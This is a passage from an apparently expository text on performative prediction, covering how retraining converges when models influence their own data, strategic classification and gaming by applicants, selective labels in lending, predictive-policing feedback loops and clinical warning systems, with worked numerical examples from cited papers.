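He assumes that the average outcome for an item is s + b × prediction. The stable signal s does not depend on the model, and b is the strength of the feedback. The platform trains with squared loss plus a penalty of λ times the squared prediction, which gives

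new prediction = (s + b × old prediction) / (1 + λ).

Retraining with penalty λ converges if and only if b lies between −(1 + λ) and 1 + λ, and the limit is then s/(1 + λ − b). A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is.

Suppose videos A and B have signals of 1 and 2 minutes, b is 3, and the platform wrongly starts with a much higher prediction for A. Without a penalty, both predictions would grow without limit. With λ = 6 they change as follows:

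| Round | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.50 |

By the fourth round, the better video has the higher prediction. But the predictions are far too low, because people end up watching A for 1.75 minutes and B for 3.5. Multiplying them by seven wouldn't fix this, because the larger predictions would increase viewing again. Retraining recovers what Hardt calls the direction of the signal, meaning the relative sizes of the predictions. Those are enough to rank videos, but a lender that compares each score with a threshold of 0.20 needs the actual probabilities.

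For this simple response, Hardt's condition agrees with the earlier theorem. The penalty makes the loss more curved, which raises γ/β from 1 to 1 + λ. His result goes further in describing the limit and in allowing the model to change the mix of inputs in almost any way. It can allow this because it assumes the model is flexible enough to fit every kind of case separately, so the mix doesn't affect the best prediction, as with the well-specified models discussed earlier.

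The result doesn't contradict Kabra and Patel either. With squared loss, retraining accounts for the average outcome but not the spread, so it can converge to a model that has the right ranking but a much higher loss than necessary.

Hardt writes that if 90 per cent of a click depends on the platform's display and 10 per cent on quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality, though this could take a long time. He also analyses a version that rescales the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of penalising them. With feedback nine times as strong as the signal, his bound on the remaining error in direction shrinks by a tenth per round, so halving it takes about seven rounds.

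The ranking is also reliable only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Hardt shows that otherwise each prediction converges to a different multiple of the signal. If an eye-catching thumbnail raises video A's b to 5.5, its limit becomes 1/(7 − 5.5) = 0.67, and it stays above B. Increasing λ to 20 restores the right order, with A at 0.06 and B at 0.11, but moves the predictions even further from actual viewing times.

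### Estimating the stable point from two updates

If feedback follows Hardt's formula, the platform doesn't have to wait for retraining to converge. Suppose it trains without a penalty and three successive predictions for an item are 1, 2.5 and 3.25. The first change is 1.5 and the second 0.75, so

b = 0.75/1.5 = 0.5.

The signal is s = 2.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, and the stable point is s/(1 − b) = 4. The platform could deploy that prediction straight away.

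However, the estimate is sensitive to small errors. If sampling noise changed the third prediction from 3.25 to 3.35, the estimated stable point would be about 4.5, and at 3.15 it would be about 3.6. This sensitivity increases as b gets closer to 1, because the formula divides by 1 − b.

Outside change is a bigger problem. Suppose the signal rises from 2 to 2.3 before the last update, perhaps because people have more free time. The third prediction is then 3.55, and the same calculation gives b = 0.7 and a stable point of 6, while the true values are 0.5 and 4.6. Hardt notes that the estimate no longer isolates the feedback when conditions vary over time. A lender could use a holdout to separate the outside change from the response to its model, then apply the calculation to the response alone.

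The method can also find a stable point that nobody should use. If b is 3, the formula predicts a viewing time of 1/(1 − 3) = −0.5 for a video with a signal s of 1, and −1 for a video with a signal of 2. Viewing time can't be negative, and the better video gets the lower prediction. When b is above 1, the direction that penalised retraining recovers is more useful than the stable point of the original problem.

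### Deploying every update or waiting

So far, each round has meant fitting a model completely and then deploying it. A firm that trains continuously has to choose how often to release its updates. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare greedy deployment, which releases the model after every case, with lazy deployment, which makes many updates before replacing the released model.

Both converge to the stable point under the same condition, ε < γ/β. The number of cases they need doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features, unlike in Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for finite samples.

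Greedy deployment makes the best use of each case when feedback is weak, because releasing a new model hardly changes the data. When feedback is close to the threshold, each release shifts the data almost as far as the update moved the model, so progress is slow. Lazy deployment avoids reacting to each of these small shifts because its training data stay the same between releases.

Lazy deployment also needs fewer releases. Under the bound for greedy deployment, reducing the squared distance from the stable point a hundredfold takes about 100 times as many releases. Lazy deployment takes only about 10 times as many if the number of cases it collects in each round grows with the square of the round number, though it uses more cases in total. Having fewer releases matters when each one has to pass tests or customers have to adapt to it.

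Simulations matched this analysis. In the credit simulation, greedy deployment did better when ε was 0.001, and lazy deployment did much better when ε was 100, a value for which neither has a guarantee. Both policies assume that people respond to a new model before the next case arrives. This is plausible when people react immediately, such as by clicking the top search result, but not when borrowers need months to pay down their cards.

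### Populations that respond slowly

When people take time to adjust, the latest data reflect earlier models as well as the current one. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the convergence theorem to this case. If ε limits how strongly both the previous distribution and the deployed model affect the new distribution, retraining converges when ε < γ/(γ + β), a stricter condition than in the original theorem.

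Their example shows why. Suppose the outcome in each round is 1 + ε × last outcome + ε × prediction, and retraining predicts the last outcome. Each prediction is then 2ε times the previous one, plus 1, so retraining converges only if ε is below ½. The effect of each prediction lasts into later rounds and accumulates. If ε is 0.6 and the firm leaves one model in place, raising its prediction by 1 eventually raises the outcome by 0.6/(1 − 0.6), or 1.5, which is more than one for one. A test that measured only the first round would find a rise of just 0.6.

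Retraining can still converge when the population responds with a delay but without this accumulation. Brown and colleagues also study a population in which one group responds to the current model, another to the previous one, and so on. In this case, retraining still converges under the original condition, ε < γ/β.

However, when people adjust slowly, shift caused by the model can look like drift with an outside cause. Suppose a lender's score predicts the share of borrowers who will miss a payment next month. For a given score, the share eventually settles at 0.10 + 0.2 × score, but it moves only a fifth of the remaining distance each month. The lender starts with a score and a missed-payment rate of 10 per cent and retrains monthly. The rate rises to 10.4 per cent after a month and 12.2 per cent after a year, heading towards 12.5 per cent. On a chart, this rise would look like the effect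 of a slowly weakening economy.

The same slowness can help retraining converge when predictions are self-defeating. Suppose that, after full adjustment, each extra point on the prediction lowers the outcome by 1.5 points. If people adjusted at once, the error would grow by half and change sign each round. If they make a fifth of the adjustment each month and the firm retrains monthly, the new prediction error is 0.8 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 times the old one, so retraining converges. If the firm waited for everyone to adjust before each retraining, the error would again grow and change sign each round.

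When retraining would converge either way, waiting for people to respond to each model before retraining mainly reduces the number of retrainings. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants, one responding to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. They compared retraining every round with retraining every third round, when all the groups had caught up. At sensitivities of 1 and 25, waiting needed fewer retrainings to converge, but retraining every round took less time in every setting they tried. At a sensitivity of 75, accuracy also rose much more slowly with waiting.

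Accuracy was usually high long before the parameters stopped changing, so a lender that wants only accuracy could stop retraining earlier than one that wants a stable model. Over the first ten rounds at a sensitivity of 25, the group that responded first received 2.4 per cent more favourable predictions than the slowest group with retraining every round, and 2.1 per cent more with waiting. The difference later disappeared, but by then a real lender would already have refused some applicants because they learned about its new model too late.

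## Why learning from mistakes is slow when people game the model

The guarantees for repeated retraining require that a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. In the credit simulation, every applicant's data changed by an amount that varied smoothly with the model's coefficients. But when the decision is yes or no, an applicant within reach of the threshold does just enough to cross it, while one slightly further away does nothing. A small change in the rule can therefore cause large changes in some applicants' data and none in others'.

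### A published rule and the cost of meeting it

Researchers call this problem strategic classification. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, credit a 2016 paper by Hardt and others with introducing it as a game in which the institution moves first. The institution publishes a rule h that accepts or refuses each possible set of features. A person with true features x then presents the features x′ that maximise

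value(h(x′)) − cost(x, x′).

Acceptance is worth 1 and refusal is worth 0, so people change their features only if they can get accepted at a cost of at most 1. If each unit of change costs c, nobody changes their features by more than 1/c.

As with the applicants who switched to Oxford shoes, gaming the model doesn't change whether a person is qualified. If the changes people made turned them into better borrowers, that would be improvement rather than gaming, and *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) finds that surprisingly different learning methods do well in that case. Gaming causes errors only when it gets unqualified people accepted, because the institution is right to accept qualified people even if they game the model.

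In some versions of the problem, people's responses are smoother. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes an early version in which people want to be as far above the threshold as possible, so they keep making an effort even after doing enough to be accepted.

### A cutoff that retraining cannot correct

In an invented example, a lender has one applicant at each score from 0 to 99, and those at 50 or above are qualified. Each applicant can add up to 10 points and adds the fewest needed to get a loan. After each round, the lender learns who was qualified, even among the people it refused, which is more than a real lender would know.

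The lender fits its first cutoff to scores that nobody has gamed and sets it at 50. The applicants at 40 to 49 all raise their scores to 50, so the lender admits 10 unqualified people. On the new data, a cutoff of 51 would refuse the 11 people now at 50, only one of whom is qualified, so the lender expects a single error. But when it publishes 51, everyone with a true score of 41 to 50 moves to 51, and the lender admits nine unqualified people.

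The lender keeps retraining and changes the cutoff whenever another one fits the latest scores better:

| Cutoff | Errors the lender expects | Errors that occur |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 51 | 1 | 9 |
| 52 | 2 | 8 |
| 53 | 3 | 7 |
| 54 | 4 | 6 |
| 55 | 5 | 5 |

With a cutoff of 55, the lender makes as many errors as it expected. Raising the cutoff to 56 would appear to cause six errors, so retraining stalls at this stable point.

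A cutoff of 60 makes no errors, because the highest unqualified applicant, at 49, can reach only 59, while the lowest qualified one, at 50, can reach 60. A lender that knows the 10-point limit can work this out before the first round. But in data collected at a cutoff of 55, a cutoff of 60 appears to make 10 errors, twice as many as at present, because it would refuse the six qualified people now at 55 and the four at 56 to 59.

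The lender doesn't need to know exactly how many points people can add. If it guessed 8, it would set the cutoff at 58 and admit two unqualified people. If it guessed 12, it would set the cutoff at 62 and refuse two qualified people. Either way it would make two errors, fewer than the five at which retraining stalls.

Retraining can also fail to settle because of how it breaks ties. When the cutoff is 55, nobody has an observed score between 45 and 54, so every cutoff from 45 to 55 fits the data equally well. A common choice is the middle of the gap, here 49.5, which means a cutoff of 50. Retraining then cycles through the same six cutoffs forever, averaging 7.5 errors. It would even move away from the perfect cutoff of 60. The gap there runs from 50 to 59, so the next cutoff would be 55 and the one after that 50.

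### Why reweighting doesn't help

This is more than covariate shift, because the relation between observed scores and repayment has changed along with the mix of scores. Each applicant is as likely to repay as before, but the lender sees only the observed scores. Only one in 11 applicants with an observed score of 50 is now qualified, whereas all of them were before the lender published its rule.

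Reweighting would therefore mislead the lender. The share of applicants at 50 has risen from 1 to 11 per cent, so the old case at that score gets a weight of 11. That applicant was qualified, so the weighted data count 11 qualified people at 50. A cutoff of 50 would appear to make no errors, but it actually makes 10. Fresh labels would reveal the change, but they would show only how applicants respond to the current cutoff.

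### Three applicants and an endless cycle

The same thing can happen when a model learns from one case at a time. The perceptron, an algorithm from 1958, keeps a weight for each feature in a list w and accepts a person when the weighted sum of their features, w·x, is at least zero. It adds a person's features to w after wrongly refusing them and subtracts those features after wrongly accepting them. If a straight line through the origin separates qualified from unqualified people with some margin, the perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes.

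Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *The Strategic Perceptron*, show that gaming breaks this guarantee. Their example has three people with two features each, and nobody can move further than 0.5:

- A is at (−1, 0) and unqualified.
- B is at (0, −1) and qualified.
- C is at (−0.5, −1) and unqualified.

A arrives first, and then B and C take turns.

1. The weights start at (0, 0), which accepts everyone. Accepting A is a mistake, so the algorithm subtracts (−1, 0) and the weights become (1, 0).
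2. The rule now accepts anyone whose first feature is at least zero. B qualifies without moving, and the algorithm is right to accept B.
3. C moves 0.5 to the right, to (0, −1), and gets in. The algorithm subtracts (0, −1), and the weights become (1, 1).
4. B is now about 0.71 from the boundary, too far to move, so the rule refuses B. The algorithm adds (0, −1), and the weights return to (1, 0).

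Steps 3 and 4 then repeat forever, and the algorithm makes a mistake at each. It receives the same features, (0, −1), labeled "unqualified" in one step and "qualified" in the other, so the two corrections cancel out.

Yet weights of (1, 0.5) would have produced no mistakes. B is 0.45 from that boundary, close enough to move across it, while A and C are both 0.89 away, which is too far. As with the cutoff of 60, the perfect rule would reject B on its true features and is correct only because B moves.

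Letting the perceptron learn a threshold doesn't solve the problem. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues give a second example in which only the first feature matters. B is at 1, C is at 0.5, and each can again move by up to 0.5. Once the threshold reaches 1, C moves up to it and is wrongly accepted. The resulting correction produces a rule that rejects everyone, and the next mistake, on B, brings the threshold back to 1. Any threshold above 1 and up to 1.5 would accept B and reject C.

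### Correcting the data with surrogate points

Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues repair the perceptron with two changes. The first makes the rule stricter by α, the greatest distance anyone can move. People who game this rule move straight towards the boundary and stop when they reach it, so only those exactly on the boundary can have moved.

The second change applies only when an unqualified person on the boundary gets in, since qualified people need no correction. The algorithm can't tell how far this person moved, so it assumes the full distance α. It updates the weights with a surrogate point, x − αw/|w|, instead of the observed features x. If the person moved less, the surrogate is too far back, but it still lies on the unqualified side of the true dividing line, so the update is safe.

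The proof follows the standard one for the perceptron. Let w* be weights for which w*·x is at least 1 for every qualified person's true features and at most −1 for every unqualified person's. Each mistake then raises w·w* by at least 1, and raises |w|² by at most (R + α)², where R is the largest distance of anyone's true features from the origin. After M mistakes,

M ≤ w·w* ≤ |w||w*| ≤ (R + α)√M |w*|,

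so M is at most (R + α)²|w*|². Without gaming, the limit is R²|w*|². In the three-person example, w* can be (4, −1), which gives limits of 21 mistakes without gaming and 44 with it.

The original perceptron gets stuck because C's false position reverses its progress. Subtracting (0, −1) lowers w·w* from 4 to 3, and the correction for B only brings it back to 4. If the algorithm first moved C back by 0.5, to (−0.5, −1), the correction would raise w·w* to 5. In this example, the stricter rule alone is enough, because after the first mistake it requires a first feature of at least 0.5, which B can just reach and C can't.

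Surrogate points also work in the cutoff example. After the first round, the lender records the 10 unqualified people at 50 as if they were at 40. Every cutoff from 41 to 50 then fits the corrected data perfectly. If the lender takes the highest, 50, and adds 10 points for gaming, it publishes 60.

This approach needs assumptions about how people move. In the basic version, the effort of moving depends on the straight-line distance, and the learner knows how much effort each move takes. If some features are harder to change than others, as when closing a card is easier than building up savings, the limit on mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues also have a version that learns how much effort moving takes, and one for people who differ slightly in how far they can move, by no more than half the margin between the dividing line and the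 nearest person. They could not find a comparable guarantee for cases where no line separates people perfectly.

Balcan and Beyhaghi (2025), in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron*, address that problem when only a small share of labels are inconsistent. Their algorithm obtains labels only for people it has refused who are close to the boundary. Those people have not gamed the rule, since they gain nothing from changing their features if the rule still refuses them. The proof assumes that true features are spread evenly over a ball, though they argue that this assumption is not critical. An employer could get such labels by interviewing rejected candidates, but a lender would have to make loans to applicants it had rejected.

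### Rules that leave people where they are

An accurate rule can still make people keep changing their features forever. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) connects this to the margin, the distance between the dividing line and the nearest person. If the margin is larger than the distance people can move, an institution can make its rule strict enough to keep out unqualified people without requiring any qualified person to move.

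In one example, four qualified people are at (−1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), and two unqualified people are at (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Each can move 0.5. Weights of (0, 1) put all six people a distance of 1 from the dividing line, so nobody needs to move when the rule becomes 0.5 stricter. Weights of (1, 2) also separate the groups, but they leave the person at (−1, 1) only 0.45 from the line, so the stricter rule makes that person move by about 0.05 every time. Both rules classify everyone correctly, so an algorithm that learns only from mistakes would not change the second rule once it reached it.

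Shen and colleagues show that the strategic perceptron can produce endless manipulation. Their main alternative corrects the data similarly, but after each case it searches for the line with the largest margin. They prove that this limits both mistakes and manipulations to a finite number. If people arrive at random, the algorithm also converges to the line with the largest margin for their true features. In tests on simulated data and on data from a lending platform, it generally made fewer mistakes and caused less manipulation than the strategic perceptron.

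This works only if the groups' scores are far enough apart. In the cutoff example, the highest unqualified and lowest qualified applicants are one point apart, and each can add 10. The only perfectly accurate cutoff is 60, so the ten qualified people at 50 to 59 have to raise their scores.

### How many mistakes learning takes

Suppose a lender has a list H of candidate rules, one of which is perfect. If applicants don't game the rules, the lender can follow the majority vote of the rules that remain on the list. Each time the vote is wrong, at least half the remaining rules are wrong, and the lender discards them. With 1,000 rules, the lender makes at most 9 mistakes, and this limit grows with ln|H|.

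Ahmadi, Blum and Yang show that this method can fail completely when people game the rule. Suppose applicants can obtain any one of ten certificates, and each of ten candidate rules accepts only people who have one particular certificate. A qualified applicant arrives without any. If the lender used any single rule, this person would get the certificate it requires and be accepted. But each certificate satisfies only one of the ten rules, so the majority vote refuses everyone. The lender has wrongly refused a qualified applicant, yet it can't discard any rule, because each would have been right on its own. If similar applicants keep coming, it makes the same mistake every time.

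Ahmadi, Blum and Yang fix this by lowering the number of votes needed. Let Δ be the largest number of other feature sets that anyone can move to. Their algorithm accepts a set of features if at least a share 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules accept it. There are then two kinds of mistake:

- If the lender accepts an unqualified person, it discards every rule that accepts the features it observed. That is at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules.
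- If it refuses a qualified person, that person could not have reached any accepted features. Each of the up to Δ + 1 feature sets within reach, including the person's own, therefore has less than 1/(Δ + 2) of the votes. So at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules refuse all of them, and the lender discards those rules.

Each mistake removes at least this share, so the total number of mistakes is at most (Δ + 2) ln|H|. With 1,000 rules (|H|) and ten possible manipulations (Δ), the limit is 12 × 6.9, or about 82 mistakes, compared with 9 without gaming.

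Some dependence on Δ is unavoidable. In a problem built like the certificate example, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang prove that any method without randomness can be forced to make at least Δ − 1 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at most one of the Δ rules. Ordinary learning would make only about ln Δ mistakes. When no rule is perfect, the lower bound is Δ times the number of mistakes the best rule makes. If that rule is wrong 20 times in 10,000 cases and Δ is 10, the lender could be forced to make at least 200 mistakes.

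These bounds describe the worst case, in which the people who arrive are the ones most likely to cause mistakes. Real applicants don't arrive in such an order, so the bounds are a poor guide to the usual number of mistakes. They do show that a lender can lower its worst-case number by choosing features that people find hard to change.

### Randomness and secrecy

A lender could try to prevent gaming by being unpredictable. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang compare two ways of choosing a rule at random. In the first, people know only the probability of each rule when they decide how to change their features. In the second, the lender draws a rule and announces it before they respond. Only the second way can guarantee that the lender's mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule become a negligible share of all cases.

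*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) gives a simple method for the case where one rule is perfect. The lender usually picks a rule at random from those it has not yet discarded, but occasionally it announces that it will accept the next applicant whatever their features. That applicant has no reason to game the rule, so the lender sees their true features and can discard every rule that would have judged them wrongly.

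With 1,000 rules and 10,000 applicants, the lender would accept people unconditionally about 2.6 per cent of the time. The expected number of mistakes is at most about 530, however many manipulations are possible. The method without randomness has a limit of about 82 mistakes if people have ten possible manipulations, but almost 7,000 if they have 1,000.

Hutton and colleagues prove that with enough applicants, even random methods can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to Δ. They also show that when no rule is perfect, the extra mistakes can grow as slowly as in ordinary learning, provided the lender may publish rules outside its original list. These results assume that the lender knows which manipulations are possible. They cite an earlier proof that, without this knowledge, the number of mistakes can grow with the number of rules rather than with its logarithm.

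Keeping the rule secret can make learning harder. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) assumes that people can't see the current rule but know the past ones, as students know last year's admission scores. People respond to an average of past rules in which each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or by the number of different true feature sets that can end up looking the same. The first factor is 10 if γ is 0.9, and the second is 11 in the cutoff example.

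Secrecy makes the data harder to interpret. When applicants know the lender's rule, those who are refused have kept their true features, which the learning methods rely on. When applicants have to guess the rule, some change their features and are still refused, so the lender no longer knows anyone's true features. The result doesn't rule out secrecy in every case, because Shao and colleagues consider people who keep learning from past decisions. A lender whose applicants had no idea what it rewards might see little gaming.

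### Who adapts faster

So far, people have responded to each rule before the institution changes it. Suppose instead that the same 100 people in the cutoff example apply every day but adjust their scores only on Mondays, while the lender retrains every night. On the first Monday, the lender admits 10 unqualified people. From Tuesday the cutoff is 51, and the lender makes one error a day until the next Monday. That week averages 2.3 errors a day. The average rises to 3 in the second week, and by the sixth week the cutoff has reached 55 and the lender makes five errors every day. Retraining faster than people adapt helps for a while, but it leads to the same stable point.

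People may also learn to expect retraining. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that the side that adapts more slowly then becomes the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails that can get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the old filter hardly matters to them, and they do best to choose emails that will lead to a favourable new one.

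Zrnic and colleagues cite a real example from a study of Uber-style ride services. Drivers sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on.

Zrnic and colleagues describe cases where the institution and the people both do better when the people lead. Suppose a feature x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome y equals the true value of x. Everyone raises x by the same amount μ, which can be at most 3. The institution predicts y as θx, and the best fit to the changed data is θ = 1/(1 + μ²).

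If the firm commits to a model, people raise x by the full 3, so its best choice is θ = 0.1. If the firm retrains quickly, people learn that a larger change makes the firm rely less on the feature. The predictions about them rise by μθ = μ/(1 + μ²), which is greatest at μ = 1.

| | Change in x | θ | Rise in predictions | Firm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm leads | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| People lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

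When people lead, they make a smaller change, get higher predictions, and leave the firm with a lower loss.

This example depends on the firm's model having no constant term. If it had one, the firm could subtract the common rise from every prediction, and neither side would care who led. The example also requires people to act together, because a single applicant has almost no effect on the retrained model and so gains nothing by holding back.

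Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, where only people with the unfavourable outcome can change their features. Neither side does worse when those people lead than when they follow. In simulations with 100 data points, having them lead helped both sides in some settings and made no difference in others. The faster side made 100 or 200 updates for each one by the slower side, a much larger gap than a lender that waits twelve months for labels could achieve.

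In the cutoff example, the lender does better by leading, because a fixed cutoff of 60 produces no errors. Frequent retraining is therefore not a general remedy for gaming, although it can work well when people expect it and moderate their behaviour.

### Spam, fraud and malware

There is more theory than evidence from real systems. Levanon and Rosenfeld wrote in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) that algorithms for strategic classification were not widely used and that work on them had been mostly theoretical.

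Spam filtering has the clearest history of people adapting to a model. *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes an arms race in which spammers sooner or later get around every new filter, and mentions a large catalogue of their tricks. It suggests that filter designers hide their methods, deceive spammers or release new filters more quickly. It also predicts that designers will put more effort into finding new features than into trying different learning algorithms. In the cutoff example, retraining on the same score can't separate people whose scores have become identical, but a new feature could.

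Releasing updates faster takes more work. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) simulates up to five rounds in which spammers adapt to a filter trained on real emails and the filter is then updated. Each round adds to the total work of keeping the filter current. The spammers' changes are simulated, so the experiment can't show how often real spammers would adapt.

Fraud detection also faces opponents who adapt. *FraudFox* (2026) combines several fraud classifiers and adjusts each one's influence as investigators confirm which orders were fraudulent. It can give recent orders more weight, and it treats the choice of these weights as itself a defence against gaming.

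Retraining on attacks can make a model easier to fool. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) altered malicious apps so that a neural network would classify them as harmless, then added them to its training data with the correct label. With only a few altered apps, the network was about as easy to fool as before. Adding more could improve its resistance, but too many could reduce it. The researchers created the attacks themselves using a known method, so the results don't show how malware writers would respond to the retrained network.

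The strongest field evidence comes from outside security. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran a large experiment in Kenya with decision rules that people could try to game. Rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change did better than rules from standard supervised learning, even when people could see exactly how the rules worked.

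## When the model's decisions hide the outcomes it needs

The lender in the cutoff example found out after each round who was qualified, even among the people it had refused. A real lender sees repayments only on the loans it makes. This problem, known as selective labels, can make retraining fail even if nobody games the model and the economy never changes.

### Wrong refusals outlast wrong loans

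Retraining corrects the model's mistakes only when they lead to loans. The self-employed applicants described earlier, whose risk the model overestimated, never get the loans that could correct the estimate. But suppose the model gives seasonal workers a 12 per cent chance of default when the true rate is 25 per cent. With a cutoff of 20 per cent, the lender lends to them, a quarter of them default, and retraining corrects the estimate.

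Bad luck can have the same effect as a bad first model. Suppose a group's true default rate is 15 per cent, and the lender makes 50 loans a year to the group and estimates the rate from the latest year alone. In any year there is a 21 per cent chance that ten or more of the 50 borrowers default, which pushes the estimate to the cutoff or above. The lender then stops lending to the group and gets no new data to correct the estimate. The chance of this happening is 69 per cent within five years and 90 per cent within ten. Using more years of data makes the mistake rarer but can't reverse it once lending has stopped.

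### Patrols that follow their own records

Police forces that use past records to decide where to patrol face the same problem. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the records show 11 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. Each day the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and they record only the crime that the patrol sees. The first district gets the patrol every day, because its count can only rise while the second district's stays at 10. If the patrol finds an incident every other day, the records stand at 61 to 10 after 100 days.

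In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyse a less rigid rule, under which the police choose a district at random each day, with each district's chance proportional to its past crime records. They represent the records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. The police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the district of that colour. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

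When crime rates are equal, the share of red balls eventually settles, but chance determines where. With 11 red and 10 black balls at the start, the share will probably end up between 32 and 73 per cent. With 1,100 and 1,000, it will probably stay between 50 and 55 per cent. A long history makes the split steadier but also preserves any bias in the old records.

If crime rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. Suppose patrols find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other. A proportional split would give the second district 52 per cent of patrols, but the urn eventually gives it all of them. The shift can be very slow. At these rates, and ignoring chance, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour would take about 37 years of daily patrols to reach a 60/40 split.

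Larger differences between districts have faster effects. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with drug-crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. The two districts with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 new incidents a day. Splitting patrols in proportion to those daily estimates would send 56.7 per cent to the first district. Over 1,000 simulated days, with old records gradually counting for less, the urn moved towards sending every patrol there.

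Residents' crime reports weaken this loop because they come in regardless of where police patrol. If reported crimes count the same as those police discover, and old records keep their full weight, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland district about 60 per cent of patrols, close to the right share. But the formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

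Their correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents. If patrols go to district A 90 per cent of the time, the police drop 90 per cent of the incidents they discover there, and only 10 per cent of those they discover in B. Let a be the chance of patrolling A, and let λ_A and λ_B be the two crime rates. The chance of adding a record is then

- a × λ_A × (1 − a) for district A
- (1 − a) × λ_B × a for district B.

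The factor a(1 − a) appears in both, so new records accumulate in the ratio of the crime rates. But with a 90/10 split and equal crime rates, the police would discard 82 per cent of the incidents they discovered. They could instead keep every incident and weight it in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

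Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial program for predicting crime. They ran 300 one-year simulations, training the program each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the correction, the predicted shares varied widely from run to run and did not approach the true ones. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the true shares. The correction required changing only the data given to the program, not the program itself.

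Neither discarding nor weighting would help in the first example, where the patrol always goes to the district with more records. The second district has no chance of a patrol, so it has no incidents to reweight. The correction works only if every district has some chance of a patrol.

### Warnings that prevent the predicted harm

Hospitals usually record the outcome, but treatment may have changed it. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of blood results die under usual care. The hospital's model warns doctors when it predicts a risk of death above 30 per cent, and the extra treatment they then give cuts deaths to 20 in 100. The new records show a 20 per cent death rate, so the retrained model no longer warns doctors about these patients. Deaths return to 40 in 100, and the next retrained model warns doctors again. In every second period, 20 of every 100 such patients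 die who would have survived with the extra treatment.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this with the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one test, a model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care. The researchers divided the data into ten periods, changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, and retrained the model after each period. They set the warning threshold to catch 90 per cent of deaths.

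When only 5 per cent of correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining left the model with a specificity (the share of survivors who get no warning) of 0.27, compared with 0.44 if warnings had no effect. The model therefore gave false alarms for 73 per cent of survivors instead of 56 per cent. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 when the model had no effect on outcomes, 0.48 when 5 per cent of correct warnings worked and 0.41 when half of them did. Most of the drop came with the first 5 per cent, perhaps partly because the simulation also assumed that 1 per cent of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe came to harm through neglect. Survivors far outnumber deaths in intensive care, so harm to even 1 per cent of them can change many labels.

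A model's decisions can also harm models that predict something else. Vaid and colleagues also simulated a warning system for kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a new model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of the deaths no longer appeared in the records, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Its developers might never know that the kidney model had affected their data.

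A warning can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a very ill patient whose death a model wrongly predicts. Doctors who trust the model may provide only palliative care, and the patient dies. The false alarm then looks correct in the record, and retraining makes similar false alarms more common.

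They simulated this loop with 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10 per cent of whom had died. Without feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated, but with feedback the old model did better. Retraining on only the latest year helps after a sudden outside change, but here it was among the worst policies because every training case came from a period when the model was influencing care. False alarms grew more slowly when the original data was kept or when doctors sometimes ignored the model.

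In one of these tests, the false-alarm rate climbed while the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients stayed almost constant. The feedback had moved the threshold but barely changed the order of the patients, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed the problem.

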